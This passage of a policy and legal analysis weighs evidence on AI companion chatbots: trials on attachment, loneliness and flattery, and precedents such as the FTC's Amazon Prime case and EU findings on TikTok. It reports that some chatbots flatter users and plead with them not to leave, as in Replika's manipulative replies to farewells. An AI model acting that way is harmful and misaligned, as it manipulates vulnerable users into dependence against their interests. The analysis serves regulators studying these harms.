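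In the same trial, moderately warm versions of the chatbot produced the most attachment, while the warmest put some people off. A rule aimed only at the most effusive companions could miss those that produce more attachment. The researchers also randomised whether the chatbot could use earlier conversations, and this memory mostly made little difference. That weakens the case for the KIDS Act's limits on memory, though memory may matter more for children or over a longer period.

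### Heavy use and worse outcomes

In a joint MIT and OpenAI trial, Fang and colleagues asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. Participants decided how long to talk beyond the minimum, and their daily averages ranged from 1 to 28 minutes. The trial is easy to misread because its most striking result did not come from the random assignment.

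People who talked to ChatGPT for longer ended the month lonelier and more dependent, and socialised less, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. This is a correlation. Someone whose marriage broke down in the second week, for example, might have talked to ChatGPT more and felt lonelier because of the breakdown.

The randomised comparisons are less alarming. At equal amounts of use, people assigned to either voice were less dependent than those assigned to text, and those assigned to the engaging voice were the least dependent. People who discussed personal topics were slightly lonelier than those who chose their own topics, but also less dependent. All of these differences were tiny, at most about a tenth of a point on the five-point dependence scale.

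Even these comparisons aren't purely random, because they are made "at equal amounts of use". The engaging voice kept people talking for 6.2 minutes a day on average, compared with 4.4 minutes for text. If a chatbot makes people dependent partly by keeping them talking, adjusting for time removes that part of the effect. A regulator's expert should also ask for the unadjusted comparison.

Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so the trial cannot show whether people would have been better off without one. Average loneliness fell slightly over the month, but Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season could explain the drop.

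### Evidence that companions help

De Freitas, who led the goodbye experiments, also co-wrote *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), which the *Journal of Consumer Research* published in 2026. In its final experiment, the researchers randomly assigned people to talk to an AI companion or to a control condition without one, then asked how lonely they felt. The average loneliness rating was 25.6 with the companion and 36.9 without it (d = 0.40).

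That is a larger effect than most of the harms in this field, and anyone weighing a companion's harms against its benefits would have to count it. But the researchers measured it immediately after a single session, and short-term relief may not last. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, warm chatbots also improved people's mood after each conversation, but this benefit shrank over the month and did not appear in the final measures of health.

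In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for three weeks either talking to the companion app Replika or playing word games. The groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or social health. But with about 90 people in each group, a simple comparison would reliably detect only effects of about d = 0.4 or more, so the study could easily have missed a modest benefit or harm.

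Chatbots designed for therapy have a better record. Goutbeek (2026), in *Who profits when AI earns your trust?*, cites controlled research in which these chatbots reduced symptoms in adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders, compared with people on waiting lists. That standard is easy to beat but realistic for many patients. A rule that treated all emotional reliance as harm would also count against these products.

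### Flattery and abstinence in the 2026 trials

Two of the strongest trials of 2026 measured people's relationships with others. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) studied 1,364 Americans for three weeks. Some discussed personal matters every other day with a flattering, neutral or challenging AI, and others used no AI. At the end, the flattering-AI group rated their satisfaction with real-world social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for the neutral-AI group (d = 0.20). The flattering-AI group did not spend less time with other people.

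The effect is small, and the researchers had labelled this measure exploratory in advance. Still, regulators would struggle to catch it with a content rule, and consumer choice may not correct it either. In a separate experiment by the same team, 54.6% of people who had tried all three styles wanted to continue with the flattering one.

Zhao and colleagues instead tested the effect of taking AI away. Two weeks without it reduced loneliness by about 0.10 standard deviations more than one day did, and the difference was 0.16 two weeks after the abstinence ended. They had designed the study to detect an effect of 0.3. When an estimate is much smaller than the effect a study was designed to detect, and is only just statistically significant, the true effect is often smaller still.

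Dropout was uneven as well. About 14% of the people assigned to two weeks did not complete the final survey, against 26% of those assigned to one day, perhaps because the one-day group stood to earn much less. The researchers reran the analysis to allow for this and got similar estimates. A more basic limitation, which they could not correct for, is that everyone in the study had agreed to give up AI for $40 a week, so the sample left out anyone too dependent to accept that offer.

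One of the trial's secondary results is a reason to be cautious about the link between heavy use and loneliness. The heaviest users did not gain the most from stopping, although they should have if long hours with a chatbot made people lonely. However, people who had held ChatGPT accounts for longer did benefit more.

### Lonely people look for companions

Surveys can't settle whether AI companions cause loneliness, mainly because of self-selection. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026), Folk and Dunn tried to separate cause from consequence by following more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. When they measured loneliness with a single question about emotional isolation, an increase in social chatbot use predicted an increase in loneliness. When they used a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected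 went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a loss of connection. Either side in a lawsuit could cite part of these results, and the researchers advise against drawing strong conclusions from them.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. People who had remained heavily engaged reported lower wellbeing, which the researchers link mainly to spending less time with others in person. But the follow-up survey measured current chatbot use, time with people and wellbeing all at once, so chatbot use may have reduced the time people spent with friends, or people who had already lost touch with friends may have turned to chatbots. Nearly two thirds of the original participants did not answer the follow-up, and they may have differed from those who did.

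Randomised trials solve this problem but create another, because they give chatbots to people who might never have wanted one. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked participants whether they would like to discuss an emotional experience with an AI or a person, then randomly assigned them to one or the other. Participants rated AI support as better than human support only if they had chosen AI. A trial that assigns companions to everybody may therefore underestimate both how much they help and how much they harm the people who seek them out.

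Participants who talked to the AI also became more willing to choose it again, whatever they had originally preferred. Shi and colleagues then reanalysed the 981-person trial and found a similar shift in preference from humans towards AI when conversations turned personal. Yet Fang and colleagues had found lower emotional dependence among people assigned to personal topics. Preferring a chatbot is evidently different from depending on it, so drafters should not use a measure of one to regulate the other.

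### Averages and changing models

An average can also hide opposite effects. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, 14% of people came to like the chatbot more without wanting it more, which looks healthy. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) describes research in which people with small social networks who sought emotional support from AI companions had lower wellbeing. That finding is correlational too, but it suggests that trials should recruit more of these users.

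The product may also change before the study ends. OpenAI estimated that one update in 2025 cut the rate of replies that broke its guidelines on emotional reliance by about 80%. A year-long study that began before this update would have measured two quite different chatbots under one name. A company can then argue, often correctly, that the published results are about a model it no longer offers.

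Updates can be useful to researchers, however, because they affect users who did not ask for them. Boles (2026), in *Chatbot attachment issues*, reports on a study in which some users grieved when their companion's personality changed. Goutbeek notes that OpenAI brought back GPT-4o within days of withdrawing it, after users who had formed emotional bonds with it protested. If a company released an update to users in random order, researchers could compare those who had received it with those still waiting. They would learn how attached people were to the old version, though grief at losing it wouldn't show that it was bad for them.

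### How many people a trial would need

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week showed signs of potentially heightened emotional attachment. Platformer calculated that this was about 1.2 million people, since ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time. OpenAI does not seem to have published a newer figure.

Suppose a regulator suspects that a new, warmer version of the chatbot would double that rate to 0.30%. A trial would give the old version to one group and the new version to another, then count the people in each who showed signs of attachment during a particular week. The usual standards are a 5% significance level, which limits false alarms when there is no real difference, and 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting the doubling if it is real. The number of people needed in each group is approximately:

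n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is 0.0015 and p₂ is 0.0030, while 1.96 and 0.84 come from the significance level and the power. The required sample is about 15,700 people per group, or more than 31,000 in total. About 23 people in the first group and 47 in the second would be expected to show signs of attachment, so the result would depend on only about 70 people. Classification errors would probably increase the required sample size.

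A smaller increase is much harder to detect. If the new version raised the rate by a fifth, to 0.18%, each group would need roughly 287,000 people. On ChatGPT's scale, that increase would still mean well over 100,000 more people showing signs of attachment every week.

A trial needs only about 390 people per group to detect a difference of d = 0.2 in an average questionnaire score, far fewer than it would need to detect a serious effect that is rare. This is one reason academic researchers study mild effects on many people rather than serious effects on a few. Kirk and colleagues' four-week trial, among the largest of its kind, had 2,028 participants across all its versions.

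A company with hundreds of millions of users could run the larger trial in a week or two as an ordinary A/B test, and it might already have the data. A regulator that wants evidence of rare effects will therefore usually need either the company's own results or the power to order a test. Ordering a test raises an ethical problem, because the company would have to give thousands of people a version that the regulator believes is harmful. The regulator could more easily justify testing a change meant to reduce attachment, such as removing the chatbot's claims to miss the user.

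### How serious a harm the evidence supports

Randomised trials show that chatbot design can change people's moods, their attachment to the chatbot and how satisfied they are with other people. This is useful evidence for a European court assessing whether a design is likely to affect users' decisions, particularly the finding that people can want a chatbot more while liking it less.

None of these trials shows that a design causes full emotional dependence, in which people struggle to cut down their use and other parts of their lives suffer. Four weeks is probably too short for that to develop, and a few minutes a day is far below the use that worries clinicians. The trials also did not test whether attachment leads people to spend money they later regret spending.

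Psychiatric harm is even harder to measure in a trial. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. A trial would need about 33,600 people per group to detect a doubling of that rate, and many of those who showed such signs would have been ill without the chatbot. Researchers also screen and monitor participants for their safety, so the people at greatest risk may never enter a trial or may get help before a crisis develops.

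European law may make these harms harder to study. Goutbeek argues that studying them in a clinical setting would cause a chatbot to be classed as a medical device, which in practice prevents the research regulators need. The FTC's "substantial injury" and the AI Act's "significant harm" standards both seem to require evidence of harms this severe. For now, a regulator would have to use trials to show that a design increases attachment, and medical records, chat logs and testimony to show what happened to particular users.

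## Evidence that proved dark patterns in cases about money

When a dark pattern costs people money, investigators can often find better evidence than an academic trial would provide, because companies test such designs on their own customers and keep the results. The fullest public record comes from the FTC's case against Amazon over Prime, its subscription for fast delivery and streaming. Amazon settled the case in September 2025 for $2.5 billion.

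### Joining and leaving Prime

The FTC's *Amended Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, Monetary Relief* (2023) accused Amazon of enrolling people in Prime without their consent and obstructing those who tried to leave. Shoppers paying for something else came to a page they could not skip. A large orange button with wording such as "Get FREE Two-Day Shipping" started a Prime trial, and a much less noticeable link declined it. The trial became a paid subscription unless the shopper cancelled.

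Joining took one or two clicks, while leaving took at least six on a computer and eight on a phone. Amazon called the cancellation process "Iliad". Clicking "End Membership" led to a page about the benefits the member would lose, then to one offering other payment plans, and then to a page with five options, of which only the last ended the membership immediately.

### What the judge decided before trial

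The FTC relied mainly on the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act (ROSCA) of 2010, which covers subscriptions that renew unless the customer cancels. The Act requires a company to clearly disclose the terms before collecting billing details, get the customer's express informed consent before charging them, and provide a simple way to cancel.

In the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order* (2025), Judge John Chun ruled without a trial that Amazon had violated ROSCA, which requires sellers to disclose terms before taking payment details. Screenshots showed that Amazon took payment details on one page and displayed Prime's terms on the next. He left it to a jury to decide whether the terms were clear, whether shoppers had consented and whether cancelling was simple, because both sides had evidence that a reasonable jury could accept.

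The judge could therefore enforce what amounted to a design rule by looking at two pages. Everything that depended on what customers noticed, understood or managed to do was still in dispute, even though the FTC had years of Amazon's internal documents. An effect-based standard for chatbots would probably lead to similar disputes, with less evidence to settle them.

The trial began on 22 September and the parties settled on its fourth day, before the jury reached a verdict, according to Goodwin's *FTC Settles with Amazon over Enrollment and Cancellation Processes for Prime Memberships* (2025). Amazon agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion to customers, without admitting or denying the allegations. According to the law firm Willkie (2025), Amazon allegedly enrolled about 35 million people without their knowledge. If the refunds were shared equally among them, each person would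 receive about $43, slightly less than the price of three months of Prime.

The case also did not test the unfairness standard by itself, because the judge treated the FTC's Section 5 claim as depending on its ROSCA claim about consent.

### Company experiments

A company's own experiments deserve the most weight in these cases, although no court has ranked the kinds of evidence. They measure what real customers do when making the decision, and a company can hardly dismiss a method it uses to run its business.

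According to the FTC, Amazon tried clearer sign-up pages four times between 2018 and 2021. In the 2018 test, staff changed the text on the orange button to "Start your 30-day FREE trial" and the link for declining to "No Thanks", and moved the price out of the small print. Amazon made similar changes across the United States in September 2020. Each time, the FTC alleged, subscriptions fell and executives had the changes undone.

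These results are strong evidence that the design affected how many people joined, but not that everyone it affected was unwilling. Suppose 100,000 shoppers see each version, and 5,000 join from the old page and 4,000 from the clearer one. The old page produced about 1,000 extra members. Some didn't know they were joining, while others may have liked Prime and would have overlooked a quieter offer. Investigators can use a randomised experiment to count the changed decisions, but they need other evidence to tell how many were unwanted.

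The public version of the complaint blacks out the size of each fall. Amazon also kept much of the evidence secret in an earlier case over children's purchases. *FTC rules don't explain excessive redactions in FTC v. Amazon* (Tushnet, 2016) criticised this secrecy because the material was relevant and contained no trade secrets. As a result, someone drafting a chatbot rule can't look up how large an effect the FTC has considered worth suing over.

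In 2022 the FTC accused Credit Karma, which shows people offers of credit, of telling them they were "pre-approved" for credit cards when lenders went on to reject almost a third of those who applied. The company had run an A/B test comparing "pre-approved" with a claim that the customer had "excellent" odds, and more people clicked on "pre-approved". The test showed that the wording influenced customers, and the rejections showed that it was false. Credit Karma agreed to pay $3 million, which the FTC said would go to people who had wasted time applying.

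When a company makes a false promise about price, its bills may be enough to prove the promise false. Mufarrige (2026), in *Prepared Remarks for Venable Advertising Law Symposium*, cites a 2026 appeals court ruling against Corpay, a payments company that sells fuel cards. The court found that Corpay had falsely told customers they would pay no transaction fees, and had not made clear enough that a per-gallon discount was not guaranteed. A court has no similar record to check when an AI tells a user "I need you!"

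Internal tests can also expose false claims about AI. Mufarrige, who directs the FTC's Bureau of Consumer Protection, describes a complaint against Workado, which advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98.3% accurate. In the company's own tests, the detector was right 53.2% of the time on non-academic writing. A company that advertises its AI companion as non-addictive would risk a similar complaint if its own tests suggested that the companion was addictive.

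### Internal messages

Internal messages come second because they can prove that a company knew about a problem and chose not to fix it. One Amazon document described unintentional enrolment as "an unspoken cancer". The FTC alleged that executives met in 2018 to discuss how many sign-ups Amazon was willing to lose to prevent unintended ones. It also alleged that in 2019 one of them told staff to improve the process "while not hurting signups".

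Partly because of these messages, the judge ruled before trial that two of the executives, Neil Lindsay and Jamil Ghani, would be personally liable for any violations the FTC proved against Amazon. Both had authority over Prime and had repeatedly received reports of customers' problems. They testified that they had not meant to break the law, but nothing else in the record supported that claim. The judge left the liability of a third executive, who had been less closely involved, to the jury.

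A change that a company makes in only one place can be as revealing as a message. In 2021, after the European Commission raised concerns, Amazon renamed a button to "Continue to Cancel" so that members wouldn't expect it to cancel immediately. It did not rename the button in the United States until October 2022.

Internal messages are weaker evidence of how many people a design affected. Several Amazon employees testified that only a few customers had joined by accident, and the company had a team to find and fix customers' frustrations. A candid memo can come from a company that takes problems seriously, so courts should be careful not to teach companies that it is safest to stop writing them. When one Amazon manager raised the issue in a group email, a vice president allegedly replied that it was "not appropriate to have this conversation over email".

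### Behavioural data

The most informative behavioural data came from people who started to cancel Prime but did not finish. Many of them neither clicked a button to keep their membership nor used any Prime benefits for the next 90 days. If Amazon's offers had changed their minds, more of them would presumably have ordered something or watched a film. They had probably given up or thought they had already cancelled.

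This evidence ranks below the messages only because it needs more interpretation. For example, Amazon had its own data suggesting customers could find, understand and complete the cancellation process, and the judge thought a jury could believe either side.

Simple trends are less reliable evidence. Vice's *FTC Sues Amazon Over Tricking Users Into Signing Up for Prime* repeats a report, based on leaked documents, that cancellations fell by 14% after Amazon introduced Iliad, its new cancellation process. Iliad may well have caused the fall, but so could a popular new series on Prime Video, and only a randomised experiment would rule that out.

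### Complaints and refund requests

Complaints mattered most in the FTC's earlier case against Amazon, over in-app purchases that children made without their parents' consent. In 2016 Judge John Coughenour ruled that Amazon's billing was unfair under Section 5. Carrier Management (2016) reports that he found substantial injury in the millions of dollars Amazon had billed without providing a way to consent, the thousands of complaints and "the time spent seeking refunds". He noted that 1,573 customers had asked for refunds and not received them.

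The number of complaints understated the problem. The judge thought Amazon's policy that purchases were final had probably discouraged people from asking for refunds. AFP (2016) reported that he also concluded from the app store's design that many customers never knew they had bought anything. The complaints proved that the harm was real and that Amazon had heard about it, but the billing records were a better measure of how large the harm was.

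Amazon's exit surveys have a similar limitation. Some people who cancelled Prime gave "I did not mean to sign up" as their reason, but the surveys missed anyone still paying without knowing it, though they may also have included a few people who had signed up deliberately and forgotten.

### Experts and outside surveys

Expert reviews and outside surveys carry the least weight because each side can commission its own. Both sides in the Prime case had such evidence, which helped leave the disputed questions to the jury.

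An expert is most useful for explaining stronger evidence, such as an experiment or a company's logs. Amazon hired Craig Rosenberg, a specialist in how people use machines, who argued that "dark pattern" was an ambiguous term and that the drops in subscriptions had other explanations. The judge excluded his testimony because Rosenberg could not explain how his decades of experience led to his conclusions, according to Expert Witness Profiler's *Human Factors Expert's Testimony on Dark Patterns Excluded* (2025). The judge allowed a marketing professor to testify for Amazon, according to Mealey's *Motion To Exclude Amazon Expert Marketing Testimony Denied In FTC Suit* (2025).

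*Former Workers Can Be Experts In FTC's Amazon Prime Trial* (Koenig, 2025) reports that the judge also let four former Amazon user-experience workers testify as both fact witnesses and experts. Former employees who had tuned a chatbot's personality could be similarly valuable, because they could describe both what the company did and why it worked.

The FTC used a survey as evidence that people had joined Amazon Prime without informed consent. The judge admitted it because it followed accepted methods, and said Amazon's criticisms affected only how much weight it deserved. A survey ranks last because it records what people say about a decision, sometimes long after they made it. It is more useful when the company has no experiments or logs to hand over.

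### Testing a personality like a button

A company can A/B test a chatbot's personality much as Amazon tested its sign-up page. For example, it could give half its new users a clingy companion and the other half a relaxed one. The results could be as useful to a regulator as Amazon's were.

However, every shopper who saw a particular Amazon page saw the same button, whereas two users of the same companion app may get different replies. In the audit by De Freitas and colleagues, Replika responded manipulatively to 31% of 200 farewells. That figure has a margin of error of about six percentage points from random variation alone. The audit is reasonable evidence of how the app usually behaves, but it doesn't show which replies a particular user received.

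The variation also makes an effect harder to detect. Suppose a new version pleads with users in 31% of goodbyes, and each plea adds 26 seconds, as the "I need you" message did in the experiment. The average goodbye would last only about 8 seconds longer. If the spread stayed the same, the effect size would fall from 0.38 to about 0.12, and the test would need roughly 1,130 people per group instead of 110, which is another reason to ask for the company's own tests.

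Existing users are hard to test fairly because a company could cite their distress at losing an affectionate companion as proof that a reserved one is worse. Testing new users avoids this problem but takes longer.

### When there is no charge to refund

If an AI companion pleads with someone who is cancelling a paid subscription, investigators can use almost the same methods as in the Prime case. They could count the people who stayed subscribed after the plea but never opened the app again.

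The same usage data would mean something different for a free chatbot. People who failed to cancel Prime and then didn't use it had shown that they didn't want it. But people who become dependent on a chatbot use it heavily, which looks just like satisfaction. Investigators would have to look for signs that users were trying to stop, such as deleting and reinstalling the app, overriding their own time limits or saying goodbye several times in one night.

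Complaints are also likely to be rarer. An unwanted subscription eventually appears on a bank statement, but users get no similar record of lost sleep. People who are attached to an AI companion may not want to complain about it, and some will defend it.

The 2016 ruling only partly supports treating lost time as an injury, because customers lost that time trying to recover money. Credit Karma is a closer precedent, since its customers lost time without paying the company anything. But that was a deception case, so it would probably not help a regulator whose only complaint was that an AI companion begged users to stay.

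The FTC has also begun to demand more evidence in AI cases. In December 2025 it set aside its own 2024 order against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake reviews. Mufarrige says the original complaint had not alleged enough facts to show a likely injury and had ignored the obvious benefits of AI. He said it was wrong to condemn a technology because someone could "potentially" misuse it. The same objection would apply to a complaint that an AI companion's personality could make users dependent, unless the FTC had evidence that dependence was likely.

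### Records to request

An investigator who asks only for a chatbot's conversations will learn what it said but not what the company knew or which alternatives it rejected. The cases about money suggest that investigators should request other kinds of evidence as well.

| Records | What they could prove |
|---|---|
| Every version of the model, its instructions and its character descriptions, with release dates | What the practice was, and which users received it |
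| Plans and full results of all A/B tests, including abandoned ones | Whether the design changed behaviour, and whether a less harmful version was available |
| Launch decisions, staff targets and bonus criteria | What the company knew, and what it rewarded |
| Training goals and the user feedback that shaped them | Whether training favoured longer or more frequent conversations, even if nobody wrote a memo about it |
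| A random sample of conversations, including goodbyes and attempts to cancel | How often the chatbot pleaded, and in what circumstances |
| Session times, deletions, reinstallations and overridden time limits, for each version | Whether people were trying to stop |
| Payments, refund requests and unfinished cancellations | Financial injury |
| Complaints and safety reports, with the number of users in the same period | Whether the company had warning, and a minimum number of people affected |

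The investigator should choose the sample of conversations, because a company could otherwise select the mildest ones. Abandoned tests are especially important. A request limited to Amazon's current design would have missed its most damaging experiments, in which it tried clearer pages and decided not to keep them.

Companies do not always keep such records voluntarily. The FTC's order against Credit Karma required it to keep its research on customers' behaviour, including A/B tests. Proskauer's *Beyond the Click-to-Cancel Rule* reports that Amazon must keep every version of its enrolment and cancellation screens. Saved chatbot screens would be almost useless without the model and instructions that produced the replies, so an investigator should ask the company to preserve those first.

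Companies may also claim that damaging records are confidential legal advice. The FTC accused Amazon of "systematic abuse of privilege claims", and the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington gave the agency 90 days as part of the remedy in its *Order Granting FTC's Motion for Sanctions* (2025). Investigators should therefore ask for a list of every record the company withholds and why.

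Unlike Amazon's sign-up pages, conversations with an AI companion may contain users' accounts of illness, grief or sex, which those users never agreed to let the government read. Investigators could reduce the intrusion by having the company run agreed searches on its own servers and hand over only the counts and a small sample of conversations, with names and other identifying details removed.

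## Evidence used in cases about compulsive use and chatbots

Regulators and juries have also acted over compulsive use and distress even when the service was free, mostly in cases about social media. But as of early December 2026, no authority appears to have found a chatbot unlawful because of a measured effect on users' emotions.

The stage each of these earlier cases reached determines how much a new case can rely on it. A complaint contains untested allegations. A preliminary finding is a regulator's view after investigating but before the company has fully responded. A settlement ends a dispute, usually without an admission or a ruling. In a verdict, jurors decide the facts between the parties without explaining their reasoning. A reasoned decision explains why the evidence was enough, though a higher court may still overturn it.

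| Case | Legal basis | Result | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission and TikTok | Duties to assess and reduce risk | Preliminary findings in February and November 2026 | No final decision |
| "Kaley" against Meta and YouTube, Los Angeles | Negligence | Verdict of $6 million, which the trial judge upheld | Both companies appealed in July 2026 |
| New Mexico against Meta | State Unfair Practices Act | Verdict of $375 million | Meta said it would appeal |
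| Italy and Replika | Data protection law | Reasoned decision with a €5 million fine | A second investigation, into training data, opened in 2025 |
| Complaint to the FTC about Replika | Unfairness and deception | Allegations only | No public FTC case |
| FTC inquiry into seven companies | Power to demand information | No finding | No published report |
| Kentucky against Character.AI | State consumer and privacy law | Allegations only | No known ruling on the merits |
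| Families against Character.AI and Google | Product liability, negligence and consumer law | Settlements, announced in January 2026 | No verdict |

### TikTok's duty to look for compulsive use

The Commission's cases against TikTok rest on the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess the risks they create (Article 34) and to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against them (Article 35). The Commission can therefore win by showing that TikTok overlooked a serious risk or did too little about it, without proving that any particular user became addicted.

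The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) concerns infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and personalised recommendations. According to the Commission, TikTok disregarded signs of compulsive use, including how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it. A company that makes AI companions could take both measures from its logs. Neither proves compulsion by itself, but a company that never looked at them would struggle to say that it had assessed the risk.

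The Commission relied on TikTok's risk reports, its internal data and documents, published research and interviews with experts, including specialists in behavioural addiction. It cited research suggesting that a constant supply of new videos may lead to compulsive behaviour and reduce self-control. Such a cautious claim would be weak evidence in a lawsuit over one person's illness, but it is better suited to a duty to assess risk, which applies before anyone knows how many people a design harms.

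The Commission also judged TikTok's safety tools by whether they worked. It thought that users could dismiss the screen-time tools too easily and that parental controls required too much time and skill from parents. A chatbot that suggests taking a break, then carries on as soon as the user taps "continue", would be open to the same criticism.

TikTok called the Commission's findings "categorically false and entirely meritless", according to Stokel-Walker's *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (2026). The Commission suggested that TikTok disable infinite scroll over time, introduce effective breaks and change its recommendations. In July the Commission reached a similar preliminary conclusion about Instagram and Facebook, whose owner Meta could be fined billions of euros, according to NL Times' *Addictive design* (2026).

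### Lawful videos that do harm by repetition

The European Commission's preliminary finding of November 2026 against TikTok's "For You" feed is the closest any regulator has come to the problem of messages that are harmless individually but harmful together. The feed recommends more of whatever a user watches. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes the danger as endless exposure to videos about subjects such as sadness, isolation or body image.

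Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* that investigators deliberately chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's own rules. They analysed about 20,000 of them with help from psychologists, psychiatrists and system design experts, and obtained internal documents. Officials said that a video of what someone eats in a day could look harmless on its own but do damage after hundreds of similar ones.

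TikTok can't answer the Commission's case simply by saying that other people made the videos, because the Commission isn't asking it to remove any. But the subject of the videos still matters, since the Commission would presumably have left alone an equally repetitive feed of nothing but gardening videos. The case is about what a design does with certain content, so it does not fully separate effect from content.

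The Commission also tested TikTok's remedies and found that refreshing the feed helped only briefly and that tapping "not interested" stopped working after a while. One official said the tests "didn't really need access to the exact algorithm". That is encouraging for anyone investigating a chatbot, because its maker may not be able to explain why the model wrote a particular reply. Officials are keeping their methods secret so that platforms can't game them. TikTok has the right to examine the evidence, but outside researchers can't yet judge how good it is.

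TikTok uses what it calls dispersion to break up runs of similar videos that its rules allow. But Isola points out in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (2026) that TikTok's own assessment supported its estimate of the remaining risk partly with the number of videos removed for breaking the rules. That number doesn't show whether someone still sees a fifth permitted video on the same theme. Isola adds that TikTok measured its user tools by how many people adopted them, which doesn't show whether they helped. A chatbot company would make the same mistake if it counted blocked messages about self-harm as evidence that users weren't becoming dependent.

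TikTok may hold better evidence than the Commission's critics had reason to expect. Martin describes an internal review, first reported by Bloomberg, of the death of Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old who killed himself in 2022 after seeing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. TikTok had put him in a control group of about 10% of its users, who did not get changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. Comparing that group with other users could show whether the changes worked. The review is also evidence that TikTok knew of the risk and had a possible remedy, although it can't show that the remedy would have saved him.

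By early December 2026 the Commission had not announced a final decision on either the addictive features or the feed. TikTok can still contest both, and a confirmed breach could cost it up to 6% of its worldwide annual revenue.

### One woman's case in Los Angeles

A Los Angeles jury had to decide whether social media had harmed one person, a 20-year-old woman known as Kaley, who said that she became addicted to YouTube and Instagram as a child and that this worsened her mental health. In March 2026, after a five-week trial, the jury found Meta and Google negligent. It awarded her $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million as punishment, ABC News reports in *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). Meta's share was $4.2 million and Google's was $1.8 million, according to KSL's *Meta asks California judge to throw out landmark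 social media addiction verdict*.

To prove that Meta was negligent, Kaley had to show that it failed to take reasonable care and that this failure was a "substantial factor" in her harm. In California, a substantial factor must contribute more than trivially to the harm, but it doesn't have to be the only cause. That mattered because Meta blamed her difficult home life and said that none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause. A rule that requires proof that a chatbot "caused" emotional dependence would be much easier to enforce if it used the same test, because people who become dependent on a companion chatbot often had troubles already.

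Jurors heard from witnesses and saw internal research. Meta's Project Myst study found that parental supervision had little association with how well teenagers controlled their social media use. This weakens the argument that families could have prevented the harm themselves. But the result came from a survey, and like the surveys of chatbot users, it can't establish what causes compulsive use.

Meta also disputed the word "addiction". Adam Mosseri, who runs Instagram, testified that he distinguishes clinical addiction from "problematic use". The jury did not have to decide whether the plaintiff's use was a clinical addiction, because negligence requires an injury but not a particular diagnosis. This helps plaintiffs in chatbot cases, since emotional dependence on a chatbot has no recognised diagnosis either.

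The trial judge, Carolyn Kuhl, refused in June to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. According to the Social Media Victims Law Center, which represents Kaley, the judge found enough evidence that Instagram's design was a substantial factor and wrote that Meta "never provided adequate warnings" about the harms to minors. The firm's *Court Upholds Historic $6M Verdict Against Meta and Google* adds that she found evidence that Meta consciously disregarded children's safety. Unlike the jury, she explained her reasons, but she was mainly deciding whether the jury's conclusions had enough support. Meta and YouTube filed their appeals in July.

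### What the experts were allowed to say

Before the trial, the companies tried to exclude all eleven experts the plaintiffs had hired to testify that social media can cause this kind of harm. The judge's ruling on them in the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Social Media Cases* (2025) is one of the most useful documents for a future chatbot case because she explains how complete the science has to be.

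California judges exclude an expert who relies on unsuitable material, gives reasons that the material doesn't support, or speculates. They aren't supposed to choose between competing experts. In a 2024 case that Judge Kuhl used as a guide, a railway worker's son blamed diesel exhaust for his father's lymphoma. No study had specifically linked the two, but an appeals court allowed an expert to infer the link from evidence about diesel and cancer in general. The court reasoned that unfinished research should not prevent the first victims of a new hazard from having their cases heard.

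She also discussed a 2023 case about a diabetes drug that allegedly caused heart failure. The expert relied on a single trial, although its researchers had warned that the result might be a false positive. The expert admitted that it could have been chance, and also ignored other studies in humans that found no link. The appeals court agreed that the jury should not hear the expert's opinion.

Existing research on chatbots could support either kind of testimony. An expert who relied only on the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues to claim that warm chatbots make people ill would risk exclusion, because the trial found no detectable effect on health. An expert who combined several trials with company data and clinical experience would have a better chance of being admitted, if they openly addressed the null results. The judge would decide only whether the jury could hear the opinion, and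 the jury could still reject it.

Convincing expert testimony that chatbots can cause dependence would not establish that a particular chatbot made a particular person dependent. Someone who claimed that a companion chatbot had done this to them would need evidence about their own life, as Kaley did.

### The defence that content caused the harm

Meta argued that Kaley was addicted to other people's content rather than to its platforms, according to Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*. The argument relies on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law that generally protects online services from liability for what their users post. The companies had also tried to use this argument against the experts, saying they had failed to separate the effects of features from those of videos and posts.

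The Los Angeles Superior Court rejected the objection as too general. Judge Kuhl accepted that the companies were not liable for harm from the content itself or for deciding to allow it. But they could be liable if a negligently designed feature was a substantial factor in the harm. At trial she repeatedly told jurors not to consider content, and she later found substantial evidence that Instagram's design had harmed Kaley "regardless of any of the content" (Insurance Journal, *Google and Meta Denied New Trial in Youth Social Media Addiction Case*, 2026).

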